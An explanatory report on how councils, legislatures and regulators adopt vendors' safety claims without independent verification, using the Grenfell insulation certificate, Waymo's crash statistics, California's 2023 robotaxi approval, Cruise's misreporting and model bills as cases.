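# How public bodies endorse technology safety claims without independent verification

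## What it means to endorse a safety claim, and to check one

In August 2014 Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which acts for council building inspectors in England and Wales, certified a foam insulation board as acceptable for use on tall buildings. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that the certificate's wording, including a typing error, came from an email from the manufacturer's product manager. The board was on the walls of Grenfell Tower, the London tower block where a fire killed 72 people.

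Public bodies often endorse safety claims made by vendors, the companies that make or sell a technology. An endorsement is any official act, such as a resolution, law, permit, certificate or finding, in which a council, legislature, regulator or certifying body repeats a vendor's claim or acts on it. The vendor benefits because customers and other officials take an official document as a sign that somebody has checked the claim. Often somebody has, and often the claim is true. An unchecked claim can also be true, but the document looks the same whether or not anyone checked the claim.

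### Five forms of endorsement

The legally weakest form of endorsement is the recital, a "whereas" clause or findings section that states facts as the reason for a resolution or law. A council resolution is itself only "a formal expression of opinion or intention", according to the City of San Diego's *City Council Resolutions and Ordinances*, while an ordinance is a law and usually needs two hearings. US courts give whereas clauses no operative force, even when Congress writes them. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2022), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes a case in which Hawaii's highest court relied on the whereas clauses of a 1993 resolution about the overthrow of the Hawaiian kingdom. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that such clauses could not change the state's rights and obligations.

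Findings sections carry a little more weight, because Congress enacts them along with the rest of a bill. Shobe, in *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes*, searched almost thirty years of federal statutes and found findings or purposes in a majority of the significant ones. Political staff write them, against the advice of Congress's professional drafters, who would rather put such material in committee reports. Courts seldom cite them, and Killion describes them as generally having no independent legal effect. But in 2002 the Supreme Court read the word "disability" in the Americans with Disabilities Act narrowly, partly because the justices thought the number of disabled Americans given in the act's findings was too small for a broad reading. Congress had to amend the act in 2008 to undo the result. A figure that a vendor supplies for a findings section probably binds nobody when the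 act passes, but years later a judge may treat it as evidence of what the legislature believed.

A statute binds people whatever its findings say, and in the United States a legislature needs very little evidence to pass one. Unless a law restricts a fundamental right, such as free speech, or singles out a protected group, courts ask only whether it has some conceivable rational basis. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993), the Supreme Court held that such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A state law that allowed a new machine on the roads because its maker called it safe would easily pass that test.

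A third-party certificate is a document in which a body other than the vendor states that a product meets a standard. It usually binds nobody. Building inspectors in England could refuse to accept one, and some did, but certificates still have practical influence. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry called certificates of this kind "a powerful marketing tool", and LABC advertised to manufacturers a "fast track" through building control, on the ground that local inspectors would not have to repeat the assessment.

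Permits and agency findings carry the most legal weight. A permit allows a vendor to sell a product or run a service that would otherwise be prohibited. An agency finding is a regulator's official conclusion of fact, such as that a chemical does not need a cancer warning. Regulators often issue the two together, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does when it registers a pesticide. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026) describes how the manufacturer submits the formula, the testing, what it knows of harmful effects and a proposed label, which the EPA reviews at length before registering the product.

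The case in that title shows how such an approval can block lawsuits. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for two decades when doctors diagnosed him with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and he sued its maker, Monsanto, for failing to warn him. According to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million, and most lower courts facing similar suits had rejected Monsanto's defence that federal law overrode them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court accepted that defence by seven votes to two. The Court reasoned that the EPA's approval of a label at registration counts as a federal "requirement", so a state may not insist on a different warning, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026). The ruling blocked thousands of lawsuits, as Roll Call's *Supreme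 Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reported, and another firm, Dechert, reads it as also covering over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. Scientists still dispute whether Roundup causes cancer, and the EPA did review the product. Even so, its approval now stops outsiders from testing the claim in these jury trials, which are a clumsy check but one the vendor does not control.

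### Words, data and tests

A public body can adopt a vendor's wording, data or choice of test, and it can adopt any one of these without the others.

Verbatim adoption, in which an official text takes over the vendor's wording with little or no change, is embarrassing because it is easy to prove. At the Grenfell hearings, the inquiry's lawyer pointed out that LABC had kept even the spaces on either side of a bracket in the manufacturer's email, as ITV News' *Grenfell insulation certificate copied ‘deliberate and dishonest’ description, inquiry hears* (2020) reported. But copied wording is a poor guide to whether anyone checked the claim.

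Suppose a town is deciding whether to let delivery robots use its pavements. A council officer writes in the resolution's recital, in her own words, that the robots have covered 40,000 miles in other towns without a serious injury. She took the figure from a slide the company showed her, and she has seen neither its incident log nor its definition of "serious". In the next town, officials run their own trial for a year, record each collision themselves and ask the local hospital about falls. Their results agree with the company's claim, and the officer drafting the resolution, short of time, pastes in the company's paragraph because it puts the matter well. Software that detects copied text would find nothing in the first town's recital, but the second town's copied paragraph has far better evidence behind it.

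The choice of test is harder to see. The second town might have counted its own collisions, but only on the wide, quiet route the company suggested. It might also have compared them with bicycle accidents because the company did. The town would then be reporting its own numbers honestly, but the company would have chosen both the question and the benchmark, meaning the rate against which a safety claim is made.

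Something similar happened with the insulation board, which was made by a company called Celotex. In February 2014, Celotex paid for a fire test of a complete wall, and the wall failed. For the second test, in May, it added fire-resisting boards at two levels of the test rig, one of which had temperature sensors, although no builder would put boards there. The wall did pass, but the result was of little use in predicting how the walls that builders were going to put up would perform in a fire.

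### Degrees of checking

Independent verification is a check by people whom the vendor neither chooses nor pays, and who have access to the underlying data or the product. Much respectable testing does not meet this standard. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran the Celotex test, was an outside body with a long history in fire research, but Celotex was its customer. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that BRE had become too close to its clients and had given up rigour and independence for the sake of its finances. A paid laboratory can still refuse to pass a client's product. In the same year as the Celotex test, BRE refused to pass a wall containing a rival board, Kingspan's K15, after flames went over the top of the rig, and it kept to that decision when Kingspan complained and said it was consulting lawyers.

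Checks differ in depth as well as in independence. The shallowest is reading the vendor's summary. Progressively deeper checks are reading the full report, reanalysing the raw data, repeating the test, and monitoring the product in use. The Celotex test shows fairly precisely what each check could have caught.

When LABC issued the certificate, it had BRE's 12-page classification report, which contained no photographs and did not mention the extra boards. The inquiry judged that even a scrupulous reader could not have guessed that anything was missing. The written description in the 32-page full test report also left out the boards, but a photograph showed a white layer behind the cladding that needed explaining. A reader of the full report could therefore have caught the problem, but two reviewers at BRE missed it. So, apparently, did the National House Building Council (NHBC), the largest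 private building-control body in England and Wales, which received a final draft and had other doubts about the test.

Re-analysing the temperature readings would probably have confirmed the pass, since nothing in the inquiry's account suggests that the readings were wrong. Re-analysis can expose bad arithmetic or a selective summary, but it can't show that the wrong thing was tested. A second laboratory that built the wall from the published description would have left out the extra boards, and its wall might well have failed, as the February wall had.

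Monitoring after approval covers harms that tests before sale are unlikely to show, such as rare accidents and slow illnesses. If a weedkiller causes a cancer that takes twenty years to appear, the evidence will be in medical records. But people will already have been exposed by then, and the vendor may hold the best records of use.

A detailed check does not make up for a lack of independence. In 2015 Celotex sent the full 32-page report to a consultancy, Exova, and asked whether four other wall designs would pass. Exova judged that three of them would. It did not know about the extra boards, because the report did not list them and Celotex did not mention them.

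### Why officials rely on vendors

Most of this reliance is ordinary, and much of it is sensible. The vendor designed the product, ran the tests and keeps the records. Pesticide law requires manufacturers to produce the safety data; otherwise taxpayers would have to fund the research behind every product a company hopes to sell. Fully repeating a fire test or a toxicology study is expensive and takes months, and an agency that insisted on it every time would approve very little. A small council has no laboratory and no reason to build one for a single decision about pavement robots. For similar reasons, legislators with too few staff accept drafts from outside groups, including model bills, which a group writes in advance and offers in several states. Some laws go further and accept a self-assessment, the vendor's own judgement that its product meets the legal requirement.

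Reliance becomes a problem when officials can no longer notice that something is wrong, or notice and carry on. Both happened with the insulation boards. An LABC official told Celotex's product manager that a board with a Class 0 surface-fire rating also counted as a material of limited combustibility. This was a basic mistake, and the product manager knew it was wrong but let it stand because it helped Celotex. A regulator that depends on a vendor for its understanding can expect the vendor to correct only the mistakes that hurt the vendor.

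NHBC's case is worse because it had doubts. It employed no specialist fire engineers after 2008 and had no in-house fire expertise until a surveyor, John Lewis, finished a master's degree in 2013. Lewis soon saw that Kingspan's board had test evidence for only one type of wall. At a meeting in January 2014, Kingspan showed NHBC a video of a blowlamp being applied to a sample, which Lewis did not regard as proof. NHBC continued to accept the board on tall buildings because, as Lewis told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, it felt that only Kingspan had detailed knowledge of how the board behaved in fire. He also feared the effect on the whole industry if NHBC changed its position. Kingspan's knowledge was a good reason to ask it for data, but NHBC also treated it as a reason not to act when the data did not arrive.

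The harm from an unverified endorsement spreads when other people rely on it instead of checking the claim themselves. A "fast track" certificate saves work only if inspectors skip their own checks, and the saving is worthwhile only if the certifier checked properly.

### Four questions to put to any case

To judge how much an endorsement is worth, a reader can ask who wrote its wording, what evidence it was based on, who could have checked it, and what happened later.

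Answering the first question means comparing documents, and the answer may be innocent. Answering the second requires the actual study, log or test, and knowing who paid for it and who chose its design. The third is whether anyone outside the vendor had the access, skill and legal power to check the claim, and if so, why they did or did not. The answer to the last may be a disaster, a lawsuit, a quiet withdrawal or years of uneventful use, and if the claim is still in dispute, there may be no answer yet.

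The cases in which all four questions can be fully answered are mostly failures. The evidence on the insulation boards exists because people died, and a public inquiry with legal powers then spent years obtaining emails, slides and sworn testimony. The police had to use European investigation orders to get documents from the French maker of the tower's cladding panels. Nobody investigates this thoroughly when a board never burned, or when a council passed a resolution about a machine that worked as its maker said it would. Documented cases can therefore show in detail how an endorsement goes wrong, but not how often. To estimate that, someone would have to draw a random sample of certificates, permits and resolutions, and trace each back to its evidence and forward to its results.

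## Driverless-car crash figures in council and state decisions

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, makes a safety claim that has mostly held up so far. Its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, and Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its policy staff have taken figures like this to city councils, state legislators and Congress, but hardly any seem to have appeared in official texts. The clearest case of a public body relying on Waymo's data dates from August 2023, when there was much less of it. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger carriers, let Waymo and a rival, Cruise, run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at any hour. The state suspended Cruise within three months.

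### How Waymo calculates its figures

Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that driverless-car operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, under its 2021 Standing General Order. No federal rule requires companies to report mileage, but Waymo publishes its own voluntarily. Its human-driver benchmark is the number of police-recorded passenger-vehicle crashes in the cities where it operates, divided by the miles people drove there, excluding freeways. Waymo counts a crash regardless of fault, but only if something touched its car.

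On this basis, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 180 crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 1,020. The gap is widest at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against a predicted 404. It is much narrower for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 against a predicted 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and careful driving can only partly prevent other drivers from hitting a car.

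Waymo adjusts the human crash rate upward to account for crashes that drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes don't reach the police, so every 68 recorded crashes represent 100 actual ones, which raises the human rate by almost half. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be smaller but still large, at about 74 per cent. Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates.

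Waymo also adjusts its benchmarks for where its cars drive. Taxis spend much of their time on busy central streets, where people may crash more often per mile, so Waymo weights each city's rate towards the areas its cars use most. This is reasonable, but outsiders will find it harder to check because it depends on where Waymo's cars went. The resulting benchmarks range from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

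### Why deaths take longer to count

About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would have roughly three fatal crashes in 270 million miles (2.7 × 1.2 = 3.2). The national rate includes rural highways, so it is only a rough guide to the rate on city streets.

Three expected fatal crashes is a very small number to test against. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as the average driver, they would still have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance more than a third of the time, by luck alone. It would therefore be hard to distinguish a company that had halved the death rate from one that had not reduced it. On these figures, injury crashes are about three hundred times as common as deaths, so a large difference in injuries shows up within a few million miles, while a large difference in deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles to detect.

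Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a "serious injury or worse" than the benchmark predicts, which works out to three crashes instead of 58. This category includes deaths but does not count them separately. A lower death rate is still likely, because the same kinds of collision cause both serious injuries and deaths.

Waymo has sometimes claimed more than this. In a November 2024 letter to the board of San Francisco's county transport authority, Waymo (2024) wrote that its cars were "already reducing traffic injuries and fatalities in the places where we operate". The letter reported 81 per cent fewer airbag crashes, 72 per cent fewer injury crashes and 57 per cent fewer police-reported crashes over 25 million miles. That distance was enough to support these figures, but the letter gave no figure for deaths. Average human drivers would have about 0.3 fatal crashes over 25 million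 miles, and three times out of four they would have none.

### Who has checked the figures

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) merged 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering several companies, into 977 incidents by combining duplicates. They read the written account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. Of the 736 incidents they could use, 22 per cent met or might have met that test. Applying it required judgement. For example, a complaint of pain usually did not count if the person left the scene.

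Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles. The institute found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although it didn't use Waymo's benchmark.

The institute's and Waymo's results agree less well for individual cities. Carrier Management (2026) lists the institute's crash reductions as 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 in Los Angeles and 35 in San Francisco, with a 4 per cent increase in Austin on a small sample. Waymo's own injury figures show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90 per cent) than in Phoenix (71 per cent). Part of the difference is that the institute counted all police-reportable crashes. It also compared Waymo's cars with drivers across the whole urban area, without weighting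 for the streets the cars use, which probably made San Francisco look worse. The percentage for a single city therefore depends heavily on the method used.

In the terms set out earlier, the study by Teoh and colleagues is an independent re-analysis with limited access. They took the mileage from Waymo's published tables and read the companies' own accounts, without video or sensor logs. They assumed that no fatal crash had gone unreported because the press would have noticed, which is sensible for deaths but wouldn't work for minor injuries. They concluded that reading accounts by hand cannot continue as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and complained about the federal data.

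Waymo's staff have published their method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Scanlon, the lead author of the benchmark paper, is also lead author of the checklist that researchers use to judge such comparisons. This is not surprising, since few people outside the companies have worked on the problem for long, but it means that Waymo's researchers helped write the criteria for judging their own work. Waymo's website also quotes David Zuby, the IIHS's research chief, under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". He praises the company for publishing its data, which a hurried reader could easily take as approval of the results.

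### What the critics say

Some critics think Waymo compares its cars with the wrong human drivers. *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, by the New York campaign group Open Plans, argued that driverless taxis would replace professional drivers, who crash far less than the public does. The group's study with a Hunter College programme found that Waymo had about 67 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than the city's for-hire vehicles, but 1.5 times their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

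This comparison is useful to a city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis, but the second figure is based on very little data. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, pointed out that one incident made up a third of the statistical case. If there were three crashes, the for-hire rate would have predicted two, and that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Kelly McGuinness, a co-author of the study, told Gothamist that the claims of robotaxi enthusiasts are "thin because they just haven't driven enough", and the study's own finding on serious crashes has the same weakness.

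Other critics ask whether whole cities get safer. During Oregon's debate on a 2026 robotaxi bill, Jeffrey Tumlin, a former head of San Francisco's transport agency, said that this was the relevant question and that the answer so far was no, according to BikePortland's *City Council cold on robotaxi bill* (2026). In support, Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. The article gives the rise in injuries as 2.6 per cent, but those totals differ by 0.4 per cent.

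City crash totals are also a poor test of Waymo's safety at this scale. Waymo drove 13.5 million miles in San Francisco in 2024, and at the company's own benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 90 injury crashes over that distance. Even if every Waymo trip had replaced a human-driven one and none had ended in a crash, the city's injury-crash total would have fallen by only a few per cent.

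### From the website to the hearing room

The central claim on Waymo's safety page is that its cars are "already making roads safer in the places where we currently operate". In January 2026 the company asked California's regulator to approve an updated safety plan for a larger service area. A footnote in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) repeats the claim almost word for word.

Oregon's legislators received the same material in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a slide deck by Magee, one of Waymo's public policy managers. One slide reuses the heading above the website's results table and gives three percentages for the 96 million miles up to June 2025. The largest is a 91 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse. Local news coverage, such as CBS News' *How will Waymo driverless robotaxis impact road safety in Sacramento?*, also included this figure. The slide omits the benchmark,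 the adjustments and the margins of error, and refers readers to the website for more.

At a Boston City Council hearing in July 2025, Waymo's Matt Walsh told councillors that the company's cars had driven over 71 million miles and that its data showed fewer injury collisions. According to Citizen Portal's *Boston committee opens review of autonomous vehicle operations* (2025), a software-written summary of the hearing, a Teamsters union official replied that the claimed benefits came from the company's own figures. The city's chief of streets made a more useful objection, that the favourable research came mostly from places with simpler street networks than Boston's. The committee took no vote.

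In February 2026 Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, restated the serious-injury figure in testimony to Congress as "10 times fewer" such crashes for the company's cars than for human drivers, Reuters reported. He also mentioned a recent independent audit of the company's safety work.

No known council resolution, bill finding or mayor's proclamation repeats these percentages, though one may well exist, because council records are scattered and hard to search. The closest match in Los Angeles is a draft resolution that the head of the city's transport department attached to a memo, *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rubio-Cornejo, 2025). One recital in the draft claims, without citing a source, that driverless cars could transform transport by minimising human error. Earlier in the memo, the department tells councillors that current rules do not give the city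 enough insight into the cars' effect on public safety. At state level, the closest match is the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which approved Waymo's San Francisco service.

| Document | Author | Wording on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety page, 2026 | Waymo | "already making roads safer in the places where we currently operate" |
| Letter to San Francisco's transport authority, 2024 | Waymo | "already reducing traffic injuries and fatalities in the places where we operate" |
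| Filing with the state regulator, 2026 | Waymo | "already making roads safer in the places where we currently operate" |
| Slides for Oregon legislators | Magee | three percentages, "over the same distance in our operating cities" |
| Draft Los Angeles resolution, 2025 | Rubio-Cornejo | benefits "by minimizing human error" |
| State order approving service, 2023 | California Public Utilities Commission | "Available data show Waymo has maintained a good safety record" |

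The first four rows share phrases and the last two do not. The Commission used Waymo's data but wrote its own sentence.

Some public bodies have copied text about driverless-car safety verbatim, but the text was not Waymo's. Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), on a state safety website, reprints the opening of the IIHS press release word for word. Colorado's transport department did much the same with a statement about the IIHS study from an association of state highway-safety offices. Copying a press release about an independent study is lazy but fairly harmless, and Alabama kept the institute's complaint about federal monitoring in the first sentence.

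### Councils that went the other way

California's cities cannot license driverless cars, which may be why their councils have had little reason to vouch for the cars' safety. The councils have mostly used resolutions to ask for data or for more power to regulate the cars.

San Francisco's council, the Board of Supervisors, unanimously adopted its *Autonomous Vehicles Declaration of Policy* in December 2022. In the first recital, the supervisors welcome the cars' potential benefits to the extent that the cars can "demonstrate a higher level of safety performance than human-controlled driving". This sensibly leaves the burden of proof with the companies. The supervisors also made the city's own support for operators, such as permits and incentives, depend on the operators addressing concerns that the city's transport agencies had set out in a letter to NHTSA. They adopted the whole letter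 "as if set forth fully herein". They thus endorsed their own agencies' claims wholesale, as a vendor would like a council to endorse its claims, although the agencies had no product to sell.

In April 2026, members of the Los Angeles City Council filed a resolution to support a state bill, SB 1246, which would require companies to have technicians at an accident within 10 minutes and one remote operator for every three cars. Most of the resolution summarises the bill. Its recitals mention "rising public safety concerns" and "these documented failures" without citing a document or giving a count. The resolution was still in committee in May, according to *SB 1246 (Cortese) / Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by LA Council Watch, an unofficial tracker. On 22 April, the Los Angeles City Council (2026) did adopt a committee report about federal investigations into Waymo, with 12 votes in favour and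 three members absent.

San Diego's council voted unanimously in September 2026 to urge the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate (*City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, Voice of San Diego, 2026). *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) mentions cars getting in the way of emergency crews.

Waymo's crash percentages do not count a taxi that blocks a fire engine for ten minutes, because it has not crashed. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city's mayor backed federal limits in July 2026 after Waymo cars jammed traffic on the Fourth of July and malfunctioned in a power cut. Collisions were the obvious thing for Waymo to measure, but the companies and the councils have often been arguing about different harms.

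Minneapolis went furthest, with its council voting 7 to 6 on 1 October 2026 to require a licensed human monitor, paid at least the minimum wage, in every driverless taxi from October 2027. Elizabeth Shaffer, who voted against, complained that those who wrote the ordinance had refused to wait for the full research report, according to coverage collected in Mill City Hall's *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026). Supporters answered that the one-year delay left time for study, but that study would have come after the rule was passed.

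The ordinance called the person a safety monitor, but much of the argument for the ordinance was about jobs. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reported that council member Robin Wonsley spoke of drivers losing their jobs. Mayor Jacob Frey, whose spokesperson called the measure "a back door ban", vetoed it the next day. The council voted 7 to 5 to override him on 15 October, two votes short of the nine needed. In that debate, Wonsley cited an estimate that Minnesota's ride-hailing drivers generate $561 million a year in economic activity. The estimate came from a union-backed think tank, which has as clear an interest in its figure as Waymo has in its own.

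Across the river from Minneapolis, St Paul's council authorised a study of driverless vehicles instead (Pofahl, 2026, *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*).

Unions have also used evidence loosely. The ATU (2026), which represents transit workers, called the cars' safety "radically overstated" in its agenda for state legislatures. The agenda's footnotes cite a Bloomberg article by the journalist David Zipper (2026), but its headline was much more cautious, that we still don't know whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Someone also filed the article as testimony with Oregon's legislature.

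### What California approved in August 2023

The decision of 10 August 2023 is the fullest example of an official body relying on driverless-car companies' safety evidence. The Commission approved applications from Waymo (Resolution TL-19144) and Cruise (Resolution TL-19145). Waymo had already been giving free driverless rides, and it could now charge for them throughout San Francisco at any hour, with no limit on its fleet size.

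The Commission set the requirements in a 2020 decision. An applicant needed a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a statement that at least one representative car had operated for 30 days, and a passenger safety plan. The decision set no maximum crash rate. The Commission read Waymo's plan, found it complete and judged its strategies reasonable. The DMV was responsible for deciding whether the car could drive safely, so the Commission refused to set limits on hours, area or the number of cars that the DMV had not set.

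Under its rules, the DMV asked the manufacturer to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe for public roads. The company made this judgement, though DMV staff could question it and could later suspend a permit.

The city's transport agencies tried to check Waymo's safety claims, and told the Commission that the company's injury-collision rate appeared to be higher than that of average human drivers. They had about six months of data and an estimated 1.9 million miles, and could see only redacted versions of the quarterly reports Waymo had submitted in confidence. The Commission found that the city's method produced "an unacceptably high degree of statistical error and uncertainty", because it extrapolated from fewer than 2 million miles to 100 million and compared the result with a national average that took no account of road type. The Commission also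 noted that a safety driver was present in all four injury collisions the city seemed to be referring to, and that in three of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

These are good objections, but they apply with more force to the Commission's own evidence. In the same resolution, it wrote that it was "encouraged by the safety record" because Waymo's reports to NHTSA showed no injuries in collisions involving its driverless cars in California. By the end of 2022, those cars had driven about 70,000 miles in San Francisco without a human driver, according to figures cited by Teoh and colleagues. At the human crash rate Waymo now uses for the city, an average driver would be expected to have about 0.5 injury crashes over that distance. The reports ran to March 2023, by which time the mileage was higher, but a record without injuries at that stage was still very weak evidence of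 safety. The Commission accepted this evidence while rejecting a larger sample that looked bad for Waymo.

The regulator acknowledged that its reporting rules might not give it enough information to spot emerging safety problems, and promised to improve them through a separate process. Cities wanted the rules improved before the approval, and Los Angeles considered asking for a rehearing.

Waymo's supporters could also cite the approval. The Bay Area Council, a business group, was among the 38 organisations and politicians who wrote to the Commission in support of the application. Its undated article *Council Pushes for Expansion of Autonomous Vehicles to Realize Safety, Environmental Benefits* claimed that even the Commission's regulators had "pushed back against hyperbolic claims" about accidents. The Commission had disputed the city's statistics, using reports that Waymo had written.

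Waymo's later record suggests that the Commission was right to approve it, on evidence that could not have told it so.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, less than eight weeks after the vote, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then started to pull the car over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

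Cruise, which General Motors owned, met officials the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had meant to play all of it, but poor internet connections had interfered in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

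The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly for misrepresenting safety information. Under the Commission's rules, this automatically suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December. Teoh and colleagues name the Cruise crash and the 2018 death caused by an Uber test car as the two incidents that led companies to shut down their programmes.

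The financial penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size, but losing the permit was serious. The case also exposed a weakness in every crash figure in this section. Cruise filed its false report under the Standing General Order, the system that supplies the crash counts for Waymo's safety page, the IIHS study and the Commission's remark about Waymo's record. There is no sign that Waymo has misreported anything, and a serious injury would be difficult to hide from passengers, bystanders and the police. But regulators discovered Cruise's omission only because they obtained the full video and compared notes, and nobody does that for the hundreds of routine reports used to calculate a percentage.

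Federal investigators are looking into a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and into Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. In November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reported that month. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The DMV's permit had covered freeways, but the benchmark on Waymo's safety page excludes them, so the 82 per cent figure is not evidence of how the cars behave there.

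## Model bills and what lobbying studies found

Waymo gave officials figures to use in their own statements, whereas General Motors (GM), which had recently bought Cruise, promoted a complete bill to state legislators in 2016 and 2017. The Safe Autonomous Vehicle (SAVE) Act would have let a carmaker run driverless fleets on public roads once it had certified its own vehicles. It would also have excluded most companies that did not build cars, including Waymo.

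A legislator who uses a model bill may copy a rule, a factual claim that justifies the rule, or both. Copying a rule is ordinary, and another state may already have tried it, but copying a factual claim is riskier because the legislature then endorses something it may never have checked. Studies of model bills mostly count copied words without separating rules from factual claims, so they show roughly how much text outside groups supply but are a poor guide to how many unchecked safety claims come with it.

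### From drafting group to statute

The best-known supplier of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a nonprofit founded in 1973 whose members include state legislators and private-sector representatives. Other groups write some of its models. At ALEC's annual meeting in July 2025, legislators and private-sector members voted to adopt a bill against taxes that single out artificial intelligence (AI). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance announced in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that it had drafted the text and that ALEC's legislators could now introduce it across the country. A company can also take a bill straight to one legislature, as the blood-testing firm Theranos did in Arizona.

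The text then needs a sponsor. Much of what outsiders know about this stage comes from a 2019 investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. Its reporters asked Joe Haveman, a Republican state senator in Michigan, about a bill that protected the packaging company Crown Cork & Seal from asbestos lawsuits. Haveman had worked on the bill with a lobbyist and thought it was fair. He said, "Somebody targeted me, and I had to do it."

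Next, the legislature's lawyers put the text into the form of a bill. In March 2017 the office of Robin Vos, speaker of Wisconsin's Assembly, sent them a bill on campus speech by the Goldwater Institute, an Arizona think tank, and asked for it to be "drafted as stated". The director of Pennsylvania's drafting office said it frequently copies from models too, and that the legislator decides whether to use the result. These lawyers make a bill fit the existing code, and nobody expects them to check whether its factual claims are true.

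Other members then co-sponsor the bill, sometimes without seeing its text. In Pennsylvania's House, sponsors circulate a short memo that summarises the bill and need not mention who wrote it. Thomas Murt, a Republican there, had signed on to 72 bills copied largely from model bills, more than any other state legislator in the country. He told reporters he was stunned. He was the main sponsor of only one, a workplace smoking ban, and said he would reconsider his support for two of the others.

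Legislators can ask at a committee hearing where a bill's claims came from. In February 2017 a Colorado committee considered ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act, which made asbestos victims claim from compensation trusts before suing companies. The sponsor, Jerry Sonnenberg, left the explanation to what he called "my experts". One of them, the lawyer Mark Behrens, has testified for the bill in at least 13 states. He co-chaired ALEC's task force on civil justice and was a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce. Sonnenberg said he had not known this. A Democrat on the committee questioned Behrens closely and voted against the bill. Colorado rejected it that year and the next, but twelve other states enacted it.

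Once a governor signs a bill, its text goes into the state's code with no sign of its origin. The Center for Public Integrity's *If corporations write a bill, should lawmakers have to tell you?* reported that critics want legislators to be required to disclose who wrote their bills. With disclosure, a committee would at least know whose evidence it was hearing.

### How many bills are copies

For the 2019 investigation, reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills from websites, news coverage and interviews. A computer program compared them with nearly one million bills, almost all from 2010 to October 2018. It found at least 10,000 bills that legislators had copied almost entirely from a model bill. More than 2,100 of these copies, about a fifth, became law.

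The 10,000 copied bills made up one per cent of the million examined, and the newspapers classified more than 4,000 of them as benefiting industry. The true share of copied bills is certainly higher, because many groups never publish their models and the program could not detect borrowed ideas in new wording. The newspapers estimated that another 10,000 bills had probably copied smaller portions of a model. In a separate analysis, the Center for Public Integrity found tens of thousands of bills with identical phrases and traced the source of the wording in dozens of them.

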